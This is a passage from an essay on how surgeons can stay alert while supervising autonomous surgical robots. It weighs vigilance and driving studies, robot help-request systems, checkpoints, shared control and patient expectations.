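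The drivers first moved the controls after an average of about 2.8 seconds in runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in the others, so reacting faster made no clear difference. Most collisions were with the curb, and some happened after false alarms, when the drivers didn't need to swerve. A surgeon who grabs the controls before understanding the problem might also cause an injury that the robot would not have.

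Drivers who answered more questions about the scene had fewer collisions in the last two of the four scenarios, but the link was not statistically significant overall. The questions came after each scenario, so the shock of a crash could have made drivers forget details. This is weak evidence that understanding matters more than speed, although it makes sense that people need to know what is happening to respond well.

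Levendovics and colleagues had no comparison group that watched the road. A surgeon who was paying attention would probably do better than someone typing a message. But the students in the experiment by Saxby and colleagues were slow to brake for a van after they took over from a self-driving car, even though they had been monitoring it.

### Illustration 1: how far an instrument moves during a delay

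Suppose a robot is moving an instrument at 5 millimetres per second in the wrong direction, and the surgeon takes three seconds to stop it. The instrument travels:

5 mm per second × 3 seconds = 15 mm

That is several times the thickness of the bowel wall. Three seconds is close to the average response time in the driving experiment at the da Vinci console, where an alarm signalled exactly when to act. Without an alarm, the surgeon would first have to notice that something was wrong, which could take much longer.

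A slower robot would give the surgeon more time to react. At 1 millimetre per second, the instrument would travel only 3 millimetres during the same three-second delay. Robots could slow down near major vessels and work faster elsewhere. If a robot stopped by itself before signalling for help, the surgeon could take half a minute to study the image.

### What applies to surgeons?

The driving and vigilance experiments suggest that surgeons' attention would suffer, but they are weaker evidence of how much. A surgeon knows what the tissue should look like and cares about the patient, so an operation is likely to hold their attention better than a pointer on a dial. The operation also moves through different stages, which may renew their interest. Surgeons might therefore stay attentive longer than Mackworth's volunteers.

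In other ways, their task would be harder. A double step looks the same every time, but a robot could fail in ways the surgeon has never seen, and the first sign might be a slight change in an instrument's angle. Most of the experiments also lasted two hours or less, and the participants knew they would soon have to respond to something. Anesthesia is only a partial precedent, because anesthesiologists do much more than watch.

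### Illustration 2: a failure once in 500 phases

Suppose one autonomous phase in 50 fails and the robot flags 90% of these failures. The share of phases with an unflagged failure is:

1/50 × 10% = 1/500

A surgeon who supervised 300 phases a year would see about six failures a year, but an unflagged failure only about once every 20 months. More than half of such surgeons would see no unflagged failures in a given year, so they would get almost no practice at spotting the failures that only they can catch.

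The flags would still protect patients. Without them, a surgeon who noticed 80% of failures would miss a failure in one of every 250 phases. With them, even a surgeon who never noticed an unflagged failure would miss one in only one of every 500 phases, as long as they responded properly to the flags. Hospitals should therefore welcome better flagging but find other ways for surgeons to practise.

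Simulators could provide that practice. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test security staff. In Levendovics and colleagues' experiment, drivers' awareness of the scene improved slightly from one scenario to the next, but they didn't take over any faster. Surgeons would need to practise on many kinds of failure, or they might learn to recognise only the ones in the training programme.

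### Robots that ask for help

If a robot can signal when it needs help, the surgeon doesn't have to notice every problem. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls tissue into a chosen shape. Five separately trained versions of its software each proposed a movement. In successful attempts, the proposed movements usually became more similar after the first step. If the differences between them did not shrink enough, the robot signaled a person to take over by remote control.

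The researchers tested the robot on pieces of chicken and beef, including difficult cases unlike those in its training. Working alone, it would have failed in 21 of 40 trials. When it could request help based on disagreement about position, it did so in 19 of those 21 trials and a person completed the task, reducing the failure rate from 52.5% to 5%. It also asked for help unnecessarily in 4 of the 19 trials it would have completed alone.

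That false-alarm rate of 21% would cause problems with a more reliable robot. In the second illustration, 490 of the 500 phases would go well, but the robot would interrupt about 103 of those unnecessarily, compared with nine correct requests. Surgeons might begin to dismiss the requests, as some endoscopists dismiss polyp alerts. The developers could set the robot to make fewer requests, but it would then miss more failures.

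The settings may also need adjusting for each new task. When Thompson and colleagues tried a two-armed task without changing them, the robot signalled for help in 7 of 10 trials, although only one needed it. A different measure, based on disagreement about rotation, was correct in every trial of the same task, but with only ten trials, that could easily be luck.

A separate safety monitor could catch some failures that the robot's own software misses. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes software that first identifies which movement the robot is making and then checks for errors typical of that movement. Its F1 score was 0.88 out of 1 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing. The software is useful as a second check but too unreliable to replace the surgeon.

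Surgeons would also need to step in without being asked. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices intervened earlier than people with more experience of robots, who gave the robot more time to solve problems itself. Waiting does little harm when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but it could be dangerous if the robot were cutting near an artery.

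### Checkpoints and shorter watches

At a planned checkpoint, the robot stops and the surgeon checks its work before it continues. The surgeon has to concentrate for a short period at a known time, which is easier than watching continuously. The best place for a checkpoint is just before a step that can't be undone.

Gallbladder removal already has a natural checkpoint. Before cutting, surgeons try to obtain the "critical view of safety", in which they can clearly identify the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder. O'Keeffe describes a study in which AI confirmed this view whenever the operating surgeons had achieved it, and did not confirm it whenever inflammation or distorted anatomy had kept them from achieving it. But most such research comes from planned operations at single hospitals on gallbladders with little inflammation, and surgeons need the least help in these cases.

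Song and colleagues proposed a second "time-out" for long robotic operations. The surgeon could also use it to hand over monitoring of the robot to a colleague, though a pause every three or four hours would come too late to catch most of the robot's mistakes.

Rotating watchers more often has better experimental support. When Mackworth let volunteers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection rate did not decline. In surgery, each change would carry some of the risks of a handover, unless two surgeons shared the case from the start.

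### Keeping the surgeon's hands in the task

A surgeon who controls one instrument while the robot controls another has a reason to keep watching. In Thompson and colleagues' two-armed task, a person operated the left arm and the robot operated the right. Colan and colleagues describe a simulation in which people controlled the grippers and AI controlled the cutting tool. These teams succeeded every time and had fewer collisions. Neither experiment tested whether the person stayed more alert.

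Another option is for the surgeon to make all the movements while the robot prevents dangerous ones. Penza and colleagues describe an orthopaedic robot that pushes back when the surgeon moves a tool across a set boundary. The surgeon stays fully involved but has to do all the tiring manual work.

Whether the surgeon stays alert probably depends on the type of involvement. Holding down the AquaBeam's pedal lets the surgeon stop the robot quickly, but the surgeon can keep a foot on a pedal while thinking about something else. Steering an instrument or choosing where the robot should cut next requires the surgeon to look at the tissue.

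### A second observer and attention monitoring

A second person might notice what the surgeon misses. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that colleagues can compensate when a surgeon at the console is less aware of the room. But when the surgeon controls more of the instruments, the team at the operating table has less to do and may also lose interest. Two observers could also each assume the other is watching. They would probably do better with separate jobs, such as one following the robot's cutting while the other checks for bleeding elsewhere.

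Monitoring the surgeon's attention is less promising for now. The da Vinci console already has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer. A robot could stop when the surgeon looked away, but the sensor can't detect whether someone looking into the viewer is concentrating. Ficarella and colleagues tried to predict slow responses from eye movements and blinks. Their predictions were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like other fatigue sensors, this method isn't accurate enough to use for deciding when a surgeon should take a break.

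### One surgeon and several robots

Supervising several robots at once would give a surgeon more to do, which might reduce boredom. But it would also bring more requests for help, and two robots might need the surgeon at the same time. Thompson and colleagues point out that a false alarm can harm someone else if it distracts the supervisor from another patient or robot. In anesthesia, patients did slightly worse when one anesthesiologist covered more than three rooms, even though another trained person was with each patient throughout.

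Until someone has tested whether one surgeon can supervise several robots, one surgeon per robot is the safer limit during any phase that could cause serious injury within seconds. A hospital could relax this limit for robots that stop safely by themselves and can stay stopped until help arrives.

### What patients expect

Patients seem open to autonomous robots if a surgeon stays involved. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at an American hospital. Of these, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous robotic surgery. About 43% were this willing if the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

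All the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot did the work. They also expected the surgeon to oversee its decisions and step in if necessary. Some worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure.

Fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers contacted took part, and the interviewers began by describing some benefits of the technology, so other patients may be less willing. The questions were also hypothetical. Even so, hospitals should not assume that a surgeon's presence in the room satisfies these expectations. A patient who agrees to the surgeon's supervision probably imagines someone who is paying attention and ready to operate, but a surgeon who has watched for two hours without incident may not be either.

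### Could autonomy leave surgeons fresher?

The best argument for autonomy is that it could spare surgeons hours of tiring manual work. One of the patients Wu and colleagues interviewed had nearly 16 hours of brain surgery and thought a robot could have taken some of the pressure off the surgeon. In the nine-hour cancer operation, a robot that reliably stripped the peritoneum might leave the surgeon with more energy to decide whether the remaining tumour can be removed.

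Colan and colleagues found that surgeons generally reported less mental and physical work when a robot helped. In one study, automating part of the needle handling cut suturing time by 20%. In another, a camera that adjusted to the stage of the task cut completion time by about 25%. Barragan and colleagues found similar benefits from automatic suction. But these studies used short tasks on models, simulators or animal tissue, so they don't show that a surgeon would be fresher several hours into an operation.

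The benefit may also depend on what the surgeon does while the robot works. Watching for mistakes takes attention, so a surgeon who supervised for three hours might have fresher arms but less attention left for the next difficult step. If a qualified colleague did the watching, the surgeon could rest properly, although the hospital would then need two surgeons.

Researchers could test this on a simulator before robots are ready to operate on patients. They could randomly assign surgeons to spend two hours operating, supervising a robot, or resting while someone else supervises. Surgeons assigned to supervise should face one robot failure, at an unpredictable time and with no alert. After the two hours, every surgeon would perform the same difficult step and deal with an unexpected bleed. The results would show whether supervising leaves surgeons fresher than operating does, and whether those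 supervising notice the failure in time.
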